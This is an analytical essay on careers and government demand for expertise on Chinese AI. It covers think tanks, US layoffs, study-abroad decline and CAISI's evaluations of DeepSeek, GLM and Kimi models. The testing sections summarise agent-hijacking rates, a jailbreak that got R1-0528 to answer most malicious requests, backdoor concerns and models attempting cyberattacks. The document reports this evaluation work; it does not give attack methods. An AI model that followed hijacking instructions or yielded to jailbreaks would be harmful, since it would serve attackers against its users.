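Research institutes produce much of the public work on Chinese AI. 80,000 Hours lists five in the United States and Britain: the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their analysts write reports, brief officials and talk to journalists, and some take part in track-two dialogues. Specialists from the last three have testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Mandarin and a degree in international relations, China studies or security studies help candidates get these jobs, and 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction to require a security clearance.

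New work on Chinese AI is easy to find. For example, the specialist newsletters Tech Buzz China and AI Proem jointly produced the researcher profiles that include Yao's in June 2026. But an institute can publish more on the subject without hiring anyone, because its analysts can switch from trade or Taiwan to DeepSeek and read more with translation software. 80,000 Hours says that China expertise is "only growing in importance and demand", but gives no staff numbers or budgets to support this.

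80,000 Hours is less encouraging about smaller employers. It is unsure how many full-time China researchers the Centre for the Governance of AI and three similar groups that study long-term risks can afford. It suggests that people who can't get a post there volunteer or work on contract, and it expects them to propose and run their own projects. It also warns that a full-time job translating material on AI safety could be hard to find, although CSET, Stanford University's DigiChina project and Jeffrey Ding's newsletter all publish English versions of Chinese documents.

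The type of employer also affects which questions analysts get to study. 80,000 Hours thinks that think tanks focused on national security may face pressure to help policymakers gain an advantage over China. Groups concerned with long-term risks have more freedom to look for ways to cooperate, but they may have no money for another China researcher. If that is right, a newcomer who wants to work on cooperation will have a harder time finding a paid job than one who wants to work on competition.

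Think-tank staff can lose access to China too. In March 2021 the Chinese government sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China, as part of its response to Western sanctions on Chinese officials. The people and institutions on its list could no longer travel to China or do business there. An expert whose value depends on relationships in Beijing takes a risk by joining an institute that might annoy the Chinese government.

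AI companies sometimes recruit from these institutes. In 2026 Anthropic made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had led the Carnegie Endowment until July, its head of global affairs. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* links the appointment to Anthropic's disputes with the US government over the previous year, so the appointment is better evidence of demand for diplomats than for China specialists.

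### Jobs inside Chinese companies

Some people could use their knowledge of Chinese AI to work on safety at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. They might study alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). 80,000 Hours describes these jobs in its review of China careers and says most of the companies it lists have done at least some work relevant to safety.

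Policy jobs take several forms. Tencent and Alibaba have research institutes that speak for them on public policy. Both companies are publicly listed, so they face more pressure than private companies to show social responsibility. DeepSeek has advertised a compliance job titled "AGI Legal Counsel" that requires legal training and some technical knowledge (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). At a company without a policy team, someone in government relations, strategy or the chief executive's office would have to raise safety.

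The main argument for taking such a job is that few people are in a position to do this work. A researcher who became senior could help write industry standards or advise government departments, and a company that took safety seriously might influence its competitors. Because most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, better safety training would also reach everyone who downloads the model, though some users would remove it. China has made it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to come through its K visa, launched in October 2025, which gives them longer stays and more freedom in how they work. They would still need strong Chinese to do well, and foreign scientists who have worked there say that fitting in is difficult.

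The main argument against joining an AI company is that a new employee might make it more successful without making it safer. 80,000 Hours advises people to join only if the leadership already cares about the risks, since it is hard for employees to change their leaders' attitudes. Outsiders can rarely tell which teams have real support, and a policy team can appear to be doing good while mostly helping the company grow. Sometimes managers pay attention only after a well-publicised accident, so an employee may need to wait years for a chance to change anything.

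People can avoid some of these problems by working at universities. Laboratories at Peking University, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University do safety research and employ people who sometimes work with AI companies but can publish their results without helping to build products. Government-linked institutes such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have more direct access to Chinese policymakers than most American think tanks have to American ones, but Chinese citizenship matters more for jobs there than for any others on this path.

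The choice depends largely on what the person would otherwise do. For a foreign safety researcher with other offers, a university laboratory looks like the better start, because it gives them time to learn which companies are serious before joining one. The risk of speeding up a company matters less for a Chinese engineer who would work for one anyway. If that engineer would otherwise spend the next few years making Kimi more capable, moving to Moonshot's safety work would probably slow the company down slightly.

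## Governments: more need, fewer specialists

Since DeepSeek released R1, the US government has had more decisions to make about Chinese AI, but it has dismissed some of the people who could have advised on them. Officials can say the country needs China specialists without hiring any, and agencies can ignore the specialists they employ or dismiss them after taking their advice.

In July 2025 a State Department office helped prepare Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, for meetings in Malaysia with Southeast Asian governments. The department announced layoffs that closed the office while he was travelling home, according to NHPR's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025). Rubio had used the staff's advice, but they still lost their jobs. Whether a government says it needs expertise, whether it funds specialist jobs and whether it uses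 specialists' advice are therefore separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

### Decisions that depend on knowing Chinese AI

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let American companies sell Nvidia's H200 chips to approved customers in China. The H200 is reportedly up to thirteen times as powerful as the chips China had obtained before, according to a critique of the administration's foreign policy by the Democratic minority on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). The Commerce Department attached some safeguards, but the government still needs people to assess the customers.

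A month later the House Select Committee on China wrote to the commerce secretary, alleging that Nvidia had given "extensive technical support" to leading Chinese AI companies with links to the Chinese military. Another House committee investigated how widely American businesses use Chinese open-weight models.

| Decision | A question that takes knowledge of Chinese AI |
|---|---|
| Which Chinese customers may buy H200 chips | Would the buyer train new models on them, and whom does it supply? |
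| How to respond to Nvidia's support for Chinese companies | Did a company work with the military, or did the military just download its model? |
| Whether to warn businesses against DeepSeek's online service | How often do Chinese officials ask AI companies for users' data? |
| How far American businesses should rely on Chinese open-weight models | Will Moonshot and its rivals go on publishing their weights? |

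No one can answer these questions from CAISI's tests, or learn from translation software how officials apply the Chinese law on access to data. Some of the answers are available outside government. Job postings that Epoch AI studied suggest that Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia chips to train large models, so a buyer might well want H200s for that purpose.

Some decisions could be made without waiting for such answers, as Australia's quick ban on DeepSeek showed. The chip decisions are better evidence that governments need expertise on Chinese AI, because an official who knows nothing about the buyers can't tell a cloud company that rents chips to banks from one that rents them to DeepSeek.

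### The State Department's layoffs

The department dismissed more than 1,300 people in July 2025. Senate Democrats put the whole reduction at nearly 15% of its workforce.

The office that helped Rubio, the Office of Multilateral Affairs, coordinated the diplomatic response to China's territorial claims in the South China Sea. The people it lost were all civil servants, who tend to stay with one subject for years, while diplomats change jobs every two or three. The department relied on them for its long-term knowledge of the subject, but they specialised in shipping lanes and reefs, so their dismissal is little evidence of a loss of expertise on Chinese AI.

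The cuts to technology offices matter more for expertise on Chinese AI. According to Senate Democrats, the State Department disbanded the office of its envoy for critical and emerging technology and dismissed experts in AI, 5G wireless, biotechnology and data policy, including people working on the White House's plan to promote exports of American AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the department was splitting up its three-year-old cyber bureau, and that experts expected this to make it harder to counter Beijing's technological ambitions.

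The State Department's layoff notice said the cuts targeted "non-core functions, duplicative or redundant offices", according to PBS's *State Department is firing over 1300 employees under Trump administration plan*. Spokespeople also said the cuts would match the workforce to new foreign policy priorities, as reported in *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (DiMolfetta, 2025). The department told NPR that teams in other offices still covered the necessary issues in the South China Sea.

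This defence has some merit. Closing a duplicate office does little harm if somebody else does the work, and even the Senate Democrats acknowledge that the department moved cyber and technology experts into new offices in three bureaus. But the dismissed officers told NPR that nobody had planned a handover. They had lost their jobs and spoke anonymously, so they were hardly neutral, but FedScoop heard a similar account from the technology side. Some employees there passed their work to colleagues in other units, then learned that some of those colleagues were leaving too.

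These accounts don't include a count of how many of the 1,300 knew anything about Chinese AI. The number may be small, since few diplomats knew about it before 2025. Losing even a few would matter if the department had only a handful to begin with, as it apparently did in quantum computing, where Senate Democrats say one dedicated expert remains. Rehiring could also be difficult. A former official told DiMolfetta that the technology specialists could earn far more in the private sector.

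The layoffs were part of a much wider reduction, which Senate Democrats put at 271,000 federal employees in 2025. They show that the alarm over DeepSeek six months earlier did not protect technology experts from a general cut. They don't show that the government had come to see Chinese AI as less important.

### Grants for languages and the volunteer interpreters

On 10 September 2025 the Department of Education told universities that it would stop funding seven programmes for language teaching and the study of foreign regions. They include the National Resource Centers, university centres for studying particular parts of the world, and a fellowship programme for students of foreign languages. The department's *Notice of Non-Continuation of Grant Award* (2025) gives as reasons that international and foreign language education was not a priority of the administration and that the programmes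 "do not advance American interests or values". The department moved the money to other grants and let universities spend what they had left until 30 September 2026 at the latest.

The grants covered every region of the world, so Chinese was only one of the subjects affected. China-US Focus' *America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability* (2026) proposes doubling the funding to about $150 million a year, which implies a previous total of about $75 million. It describes the funding as stagnant, although the department had ended the grants eight months earlier.

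The Defense Department also appears to have given up a source of linguists, the National Language Service Corps, whose volunteers interpret and translate for federal agencies when they run short. In December 2025, the corps's website announced that it would end operations on 14 March 2026, according to *Dismantling the NLSC Threatens America's Language Readiness* (2025), an opinion piece in Fair Observer. The department had not explained why. The U.S. Code allows the defense secretary to maintain the corps but does not require it, so the secretary could end it without asking Congress.

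The decision is odd because the department's own language office had only praise for the corps. The Defense Language and National Security Education Office's *2025 NSEP Annual Report* counts more than 12,500 members, who together speak 550 languages and dialects, and calls the corps "directly aligned" with defence priorities. In 2025 its members interpreted or translated Chinese, Japanese and Korean for the US Marines in the Pacific. The loss to expertise on Chinese AI is probably modest, because an interpreter would not usually know which Chinese start-up owns a data centre, and software can now do much of the plain translation.

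The same department still pays to train new speakers of Chinese through its Language Flagship programme, which supports Mandarin teaching at eight American universities. In 2025–26, 47 of the 82 trainee military officers taking Flagship courses were studying Mandarin. The teaching seems to work, since 70% of the students who finished the programme's final year in 2025, across all its languages, could speak at a professional level. Students of Chinese now spend that year in Taiwan or at a military language school in California.

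The same office runs the Boren awards, which pay for long periods of language study abroad in exchange for at least a year in a federal national security job. It made 213 awards in 2025, 99 of them for East Asia and the Pacific. Only 28 of the 213 went to students of science, engineering or mathematics, the group most likely to understand a DeepSeek paper.

### The US-China Education Trust's study

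The US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington nonprofit that supports educational exchange, assembled eight scholars and former officials to find out why so few Americans now study in China. They consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals in the two countries between September 2025 and January 2026, and most of the group travelled to Beijing in December. They published the results in USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026).

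About 11,000 Americans were studying in China in 2019. USCET estimates that fewer than 2,000 a year now study there, most of them undergraduates on short courses. It expects a critical shortage of people with first-hand knowledge of China within a decade, as the specialists who trained there in easier times retire.

| | Americans studying in China | Chinese studying in the United States |
|---|---|---|
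| Just before the pandemic | About 11,000 (2019) | 372,532 (2019–20) |
| Latest figure | Fewer than 2,000 (estimate) | 254,458 (2025–26) |

The figures for Chinese students come from the Straits Times story *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026) and Childs's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). Americans are still interested in studying abroad. A record number went to Taiwan in 2024–25, and 313,824 went abroad in all, so China's share was probably well under 1%.

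The decline began long before DeepSeek. The number of Americans studying in China peaked in 2012 and fell to about 300 during the pandemic. David Lampton, the China scholar who chaired the USCET group, says the decline started with the barriers American researchers faced in China after Xi Jinping came to power. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University blames Trump's first trade war.

USCET found causes in both countries. China denies visas to some scholars because of what they study, and a few well-publicised bans on leaving the country have frightened others. In the United States, several federal programmes that paid for study in China, including the Fulbright fellowships, closed there during the pandemic and had not reopened by March 2026. Many students also believe that time in China would prevent them from getting a security clearance.

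Universities have extended rules meant to protect scientific research to every discipline. Some states have gone further, and public universities there have cancelled study trips and stopped ordering Chinese books and datasets. Translation software does not help researchers whose libraries are not allowed to buy the documents they need.

The group made eight recommendations. It wants Washington to restore funding for study in China, create a new fellowship, and say publicly that the country needs people who have studied there. It also asks for clearer guidance on security clearances and better preparation for students before they travel. It wants universities to relax their research rules for the humanities and social sciences, and American campuses in China to host more scholars. It recommends that the two governments hold regular talks on education, as they already do on trade and military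 communications, and that American officials and universities press China to make research there easier.

None of the eight recommendations would have a federal agency hire more China specialists. The omission is understandable because the group set out to study education, but it means Washington could adopt all eight and still have no jobs for the graduates.

The study has other limits as evidence about AI. Of the 57 organisations USCET lists as consulted, 32 are educational institutions, many of which run the programmes the study recommends saving. The companies include Johnson & Johnson, Mars and Visa, but no AI company. USCET gives no count of today's specialists or of vacant government posts, so its forecast of a shortage is based on falling student numbers and what people told the group. The forecast is plausible, because people who never lived in China can't later supply the knowledge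 they would have gained there, but it doesn't show how many specialists the government will lack.

USCET also limited its study to the social sciences and humanities. A political scientist who spends a year in Beijing may gain one kind of China AI expertise by learning how ministries make policy. But engineers can more easily form working relationships with AI engineers, as Matt White did with Chinese developers through PyTorch. USCET accepts stricter rules for science and engineering, so its proposals would do least for the Americans best placed to form those relationships.

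There is a real security case for those rules. USCET acknowledges that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. The China-US Focus article accepts the danger but argues that "strategic blindness" is the greater one. For AI, I find the choice harder, because the friendships through which Washington could learn most about Chinese laboratories are also the ones through which American secrets could leak.

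The US Embassy in Beijing, which is part of the State Department, paid for the study of why Americans no longer learn about China first-hand. A few months earlier, another part of the department had dismissed people who knew the region. At the launch in March 2026, Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, called deep American knowledge of the country a national security imperative, according to USCET's *Event recap*, a view that officials in either party could express without committing any money.

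### Britain and the European Union

Britain's most visible response to Chinese models has been UK AISI's testing, which requires engineers more than experts on Chinese politics. The Czech government did not need detailed knowledge of DeepSeek to restrict it.

Europe has also lost some of its access to China, for example when Beijing sanctioned the Mercator Institute. American capacity has shrunk partly because of decisions in Washington, which a later administration could reverse, but a European government can't restore access that Beijing has withdrawn. These individual cases don't show whether London or Brussels has hired more China specialists since R1.

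### Whether scarcity makes specialists more valuable

Having fewer trained people does not necessarily make each one more valuable, because that also depends on whether agencies are competing for them. USCET found that some agencies that rely on people with experience of China struggle to recruit, partly because applicants worry about security clearances or long waits for them. Those vacancies are real demand, but a department can have trouble filling some China posts while it abolishes others where specialists could have been useful.

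The best available evidence on hiring comes from the Defense Department's language office, which advertises jobs that federal agencies reserve for people who have held its scholarships. It posted 1,364 of these announcements from 2010 to 2025, about 85 a year, but only 41 in 2025. The jobs cover all languages, agencies also recruit in other ways, and one year in which the whole government was shrinking can't establish a trend. Still, if agencies had badly wanted more people with foreign languages in the year of DeepSeek, the demand should have shown up here, among other places.

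Since 1994, scholarship holders have taken 4,386 jobs in the government's priority national security agencies, including 1,729 at the Defense Department and 1,665 at the State Department. Cuts at State therefore weaken a training scheme that the Pentagon pays for. State still ranked second among employers of Boren award holders in 2025, so this route into government remained open.

Layoffs and falling student numbers also affect the scarcity of specialists at different times. When an agency dismisses experienced people, other employers can hire specialists more easily. Henrietta Levin, a deputy China coordinator at the State Department under President Biden, now works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Other former officials can advise companies or write for the public. Their knowledge remains available in Washington, and a think tank looking for a China analyst in late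 2025 may have had unusually strong candidates to choose from.

Because of the shortage of students, someone who starts learning Mandarin now will compete in the 2030s with fewer people who have lived in China. China Focus' *U.S. Risks Losing China Expertise as Exchanges Decline, Report Warns* quotes Charlie Howes, an American entrepreneur in Shanghai, as saying that only seven Americans from NYU Shanghai's class of 2025 stayed in China after graduating. Those seven may be very valuable to American employers in 2035 if there is still demand for what they know.

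The formula for marginal value divides by the number of people already working in a field, so if a field loses 15% of its people and nothing else changes, one more person in it is worth about 18% more (1 ÷ 0.85). Suppose, as an invented example, that the cuts also halve a newcomer's chance of getting a post in which anyone will use the work. A specialist who gets such a post is still worth about 18% more, but the expected value of entering the field falls by about 41% for a student deciding whether to try (1 − 1.18 × 0.5).

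There is less evidence on whether officials listen to specialists. Rubio's trip shows that a secretary of state used his department's experts on the South China Sea. The H200 decision is harder to interpret. The Senate Democrats call it misguided and many specialists dislike it, but officials may still have consulted some of them, and people who know Chinese AI well disagree about chip sales.

Some specialists do seem to have influence. Anthony Convertino studied in Beijing on a Boren scholarship in 2016 and now leads the Defense Department's advice on its dealings with China over space security, so time in China did not keep him from sensitive work. But his post is in space policy, and neither it nor the State Department's new technology offices are evidence of a unit devoted to Chinese AI.

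At the USCET launch, Mark Lambert, the State Department's China coordinator until January 2025, compared the 2,000 Americans in China to a "tiny little puddle" beside the quarter of a million Chinese in America, and warned that the imbalance makes miscalculation more likely (Yifan Xu, *US policies fuel critical shortage of China experts*, China Daily, 2026). The comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, since most Chinese students in America are learning engineering or business and will never advise Beijing. China Daily is state-run and had an interest in publicizing an American official's complaint about American policy.

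The China-US Focus article comes closest to connecting the training with the jobs. It proposes a "China Track" in the civil service, with a career path for people who develop deep knowledge of the country, and 1,000 fellowships a year that would require government or public service afterwards. The fellowships would cost $150 million to $200 million a year, or up to $200,000 each, and there would be nearly five times as many of them as there were Boren awards in 2025. The government had just let its language grants lapse, so it seems unlikely to pay for that soon. A few permanent posts for people who know Chinese AI, in the offices that decide on chip sales, would cost far less and would give new graduates jobs to apply for.

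## Testing Chinese models

While the State Department was dismissing technology experts in the summer of 2025, a small office in the Commerce Department got more work on Chinese AI. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included assessing international AI competition and the spread of foreign AI systems, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

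The White House went further in July. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of them. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, CAISI was to check how closely the models followed the Communist Party's line. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was also to look for security weaknesses, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours a developer could plant in a model. CAISI counts seventeen tasks for itself in the plan, so Chinese models are only part of its work.

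By October 2026 the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The office's listed duties still include testing "adversary" systems (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

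### From download to report

CAISI has concentrated on whichever Chinese model looked strongest at the time, which made it easy to choose GLM-5.2 for its July 2026 assessment. UK AISI chose open-weight models for its cyber tests in much the same way.

Z.ai had put GLM-5.2's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. It used a slightly compressed version because Z.ai seemed to offer its customers the same one. CAISI warned that tests of the online service might give different results, especially on security. Running its own copy let it keep its private test questions away from Z.ai. But a test of downloaded weights can't show what a company's online service does with its users' data.

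Next, CAISI checked its setup, as it had with V4, by repeating two of Z.ai's published tests. It then ran nine ability benchmarks and three private test sets on security and misuse, mostly using UK AISI's testing software, Inspect. For the ability tests, CAISI used American models with the companies' outer safety filters off to measure everything the models could do, but it left the filters on for the security and misuse tests because the public uses the models that way.

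CAISI also compared its coding results with Z.ai's claims, but it couldn't do the same for cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards because Z.ai had published no results on them. The report's background on the company covers its founding by Tsinghua researchers, its first models, its stock market listing and its 2025 revenue of $105 million, all of which an investor could have found. CAISI left out Z.ai's sales to government bodies and the US trade restrictions on the company.

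| Stage | What engineers do | What knowledge of China adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Compare scores | Early notice of a little-known company |
| Hosting the weights | Set up servers and check the configuration | Nothing |
| Testing ability, security and misuse | Build and run the tests | Nothing |
| Testing for censorship | Run the questions in several languages | The questions, the list of official positions and the judging |
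| Checking the developer's claims | Repeat the developer's tests | Claims that the company made only in Chinese |
| Writing the report | Explain the results | The company's owners, customers and ties to the state |

CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results 31 days after the model came out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a translation of its report in the Chinese journal 文化纵横. UK AISI and CAISI finished a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in a week, but only by restricting it to a few cyber tests. Meeting a 72-hour deadline would leave time for even fewer tests, so the government would have to rely more on people who already knew the company.

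### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, no government agency had published a comprehensive comparison of this kind before.

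The largest differences were in security. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, can be hijacked into following someone else's instructions instead of the user's. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as those running on the American frontier models. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 then responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

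Other testers had already found that DeepSeek's models refused less. Written answers to a House committee, apparently from Anthropic (U.S. Congress, 2025), describe a test with 24 questions about biological weapons that experts considered worrying. R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it was not a neutral tester, but it reported that its own models refused only about half the questions. It also concluded that the R1 models did not create materially new risks to national security.

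DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Communist Party's inaccurate or misleading claims as the American models did, though the rates were low. V3.1 went along with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

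GLM-5.2 did much better on security nine months later. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though CAISI's custom attacks were more successful against it than against closed American models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that required building working attacks on software. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than American ones.

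CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards. A high refusal rate is therefore better evidence of a company's care than of what a determined criminal could do with the model. The comparison with American products is still fair for an ordinary business deciding what to install, because it would get the Chinese model without any external filters.

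An engineer could do all of this security testing, and search for backdoors, without knowing anything about China. Backdoors may worry officials most, but CAISI still lists the feasibility of detecting them as a research topic, so a clean result on hijacking tests is not evidence that a model has no backdoors.

### Censorship by language

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship in four languages at the end of 2025. It asked politically sensitive questions and calculated the average percentage of the Party's talking points that the model went along with. The model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

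A tester who asked only in English would have missed nearly three-quarters of the effect. Translation software could supply the Chinese questions, but listing the official positions still takes knowledge of what the Party currently claims and how it words those claims. Someone also has to decide which answers are misleading. A judge who knew little about China might count a true statement as propaganda because the Party also makes it, such as that Chinese living standards have risen enormously since the 1970s. The same judge might miss a false claim in neutral language.

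Vals AI, a company that tests models, found the same pattern in a much larger group of models (Ozerov 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when the question was in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models. Questions in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan, produced slightly less favourable answers than those in Simplified Chinese.

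Ozerov also found that counting refusals is a poor way to measure censorship. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead. During routine work, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. An editor who didn't know the terms could easily miss them.

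The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* uses the Chinese term for this behaviour, *yulun daoxiang*, or the guidance of public opinion. The Party's policy is to shape what people think as well as restrict what they say. The agency found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance. Ozerov similarly reports that altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models leaned less towards Beijing, but that the original lean sometimes came back.

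Chinese models' answers don't always favour Beijing, however. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited the United Nations among its sources. Chinese models were generally less favourable to China when they were told they were working for a company in the United States or when they were used as coding agents.

These tests also depend on definitions that specialists could dispute. CAISI counts claims that are inaccurate or misleading. Ozerov counts any answer that agrees with an official position or describes the government positively from a Western liberal point of view, so a model could get a high score without saying anything false. When Vals AI forced models to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned more about what the tester expected. Experience in designing tests helps with that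 problem, but knowledge of Chinese politics doesn't.

### Whom CAISI recruits

In February 2026 CAISI advertised for a member of its Frontier Assessment team at a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (NIST, 2026) lists duties including testing foreign AI systems, tracking strategic competition and briefing officials. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering, but NIST did not ask for Chinese language skills or knowledge of China.

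NIST hired under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", so the shortage the government formally recognised here was of technical staff. The highest salary NIST offered was about $68,000 below the lowest Anthropic offered its Geopolitics Analyst.

CAISI's general appeal for staff in December 2025 was similar to the earlier advert. It listed software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cyber and biology, and people skilled in measurement. China specialists were covered only by implication, under "other talent with a passion for AI", even though CAISI's projects on the same page included "measuring foreign political bias in models", the one kind of test that needs them.

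CAISI may get specialists' help in other ways. It built some of its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, and it works with the intelligence services, which employ Chinese linguists. The State and Commerce Departments have also asked Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, according to a government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*. If CAISI borrows specialists from the State Department, the layoffs there could weaken its tests even if its own budget doesn't change.

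Only a small part of testing therefore requires China specialists to establish the facts. CAISI listed six main findings about DeepSeek, on performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, narratives and adoption, and only the one on narratives clearly required knowledge of China. Its 2026 assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain no censorship results.

The specialist's work is also easy to reuse. Once someone has written good questions and a list of official positions, engineers can use them to test every new model, and the specialist only has to update them as the Party's line changes. Two or three good specialists might be enough for a whole testing body. The first would be very valuable, but a tenth would add almost nothing. Better Chinese models have given CAISI much more testing to do, but nearly all the extra work is for engineers.

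### "American vs. adversary AI"

Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". His other remarks claimed more than the measurements showed. Some of the scores below come from a table that CAISI published with its Kimi K2 Thinking results.

| Lutnick's words | What CAISI measured |
|---|---|
| "American AI dominates" | The best American model won on almost every benchmark, but V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on two mathematics tests, by 86% to 82% and 78% to 67% |
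| DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks, but on a broad test of knowledge V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2% |
| "Relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" | DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack and jailbreak, but CAISI tested no other foreign company's models |

The last remark is weaker now that GLM-5.2, a model from a different Chinese company, has resisted the publicly known hijacking attacks. The cost comparison has also changed. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

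The secretary's summary of the report spread faster than its details. MeriTalk repeated his word "dominates" in its headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

Researchers as well as ministers have exaggerated in this way. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* examined how DeepSeek-V3 responded to more than 400 invented international crises. It warned of a "troubling tendency" towards escalation that DeepSeek shared with other Chinese models. But its own analysis could not distinguish DeepSeek from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro or one of Meta's Llama models. Several Chinese and American models had the problem, but the paper's full title names only DeepSeek.

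There are good reasons to trust CAISI's measurements anyway. It has published results that favour Chinese companies, including V4 Pro's lower cost. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, and anyone can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. Its pages on K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain no remarks by politicians.

The doubts about CAISI concern its independence. The White House told it to publish "as appropriate", which leaves room to hold back results that embarrass American companies. One of its duties is to help ensure American dominance of international standards, an awkward goal for a body that wants other countries to accept its tests. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning in October 2026 to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official gave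 poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. The move would not prove interference, but it would bring the people who run the tests closer to those who want to use the results.

The editors of 文化纵横 told Chinese readers to read the think tank's report on Chinese AI critically, saying its talk of security threats was a way of lobbying for the suppression of China. They could easily say the same of a test that a cabinet secretary introduces as a contest with an adversary. No one seems to have measured how much this affects trust in CAISI abroad.

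It probably does the most damage to the censorship results. An engineer in Brazil can rerun a coding test and get a similar score, whatever Lutnick says. But whether an answer about Taiwan is misleading is a matter of judgement, and outsiders have to trust the person judging. Independent China specialists could make those results far more convincing by publishing their questions and reasoning, so a specialist might do more good outside CAISI than inside it.

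### British and Chinese testers

UK AISI, a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, is the most useful check on CAISI's results. Its separate cyber tests of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also showed a lag of months. Britain is an American ally, so sceptics in Beijing may not be persuaded, but the institute did not present its findings as a victory for either country. Hong Kong's South China Morning Post accepted the joint K3 result in its headline, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). UK AISI's published work on Chinese models is about cyber ability, so it cannot be used to check CAISI's results on censorship.

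In July 2026 Chinese authorities began work on a national safety benchmark aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The following month Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*).

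Such openness is rare. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found a published safety result for only 31 (3.6%). Nine of the models had a published result by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run unpublished tests, and the total must include many small models that few people use.

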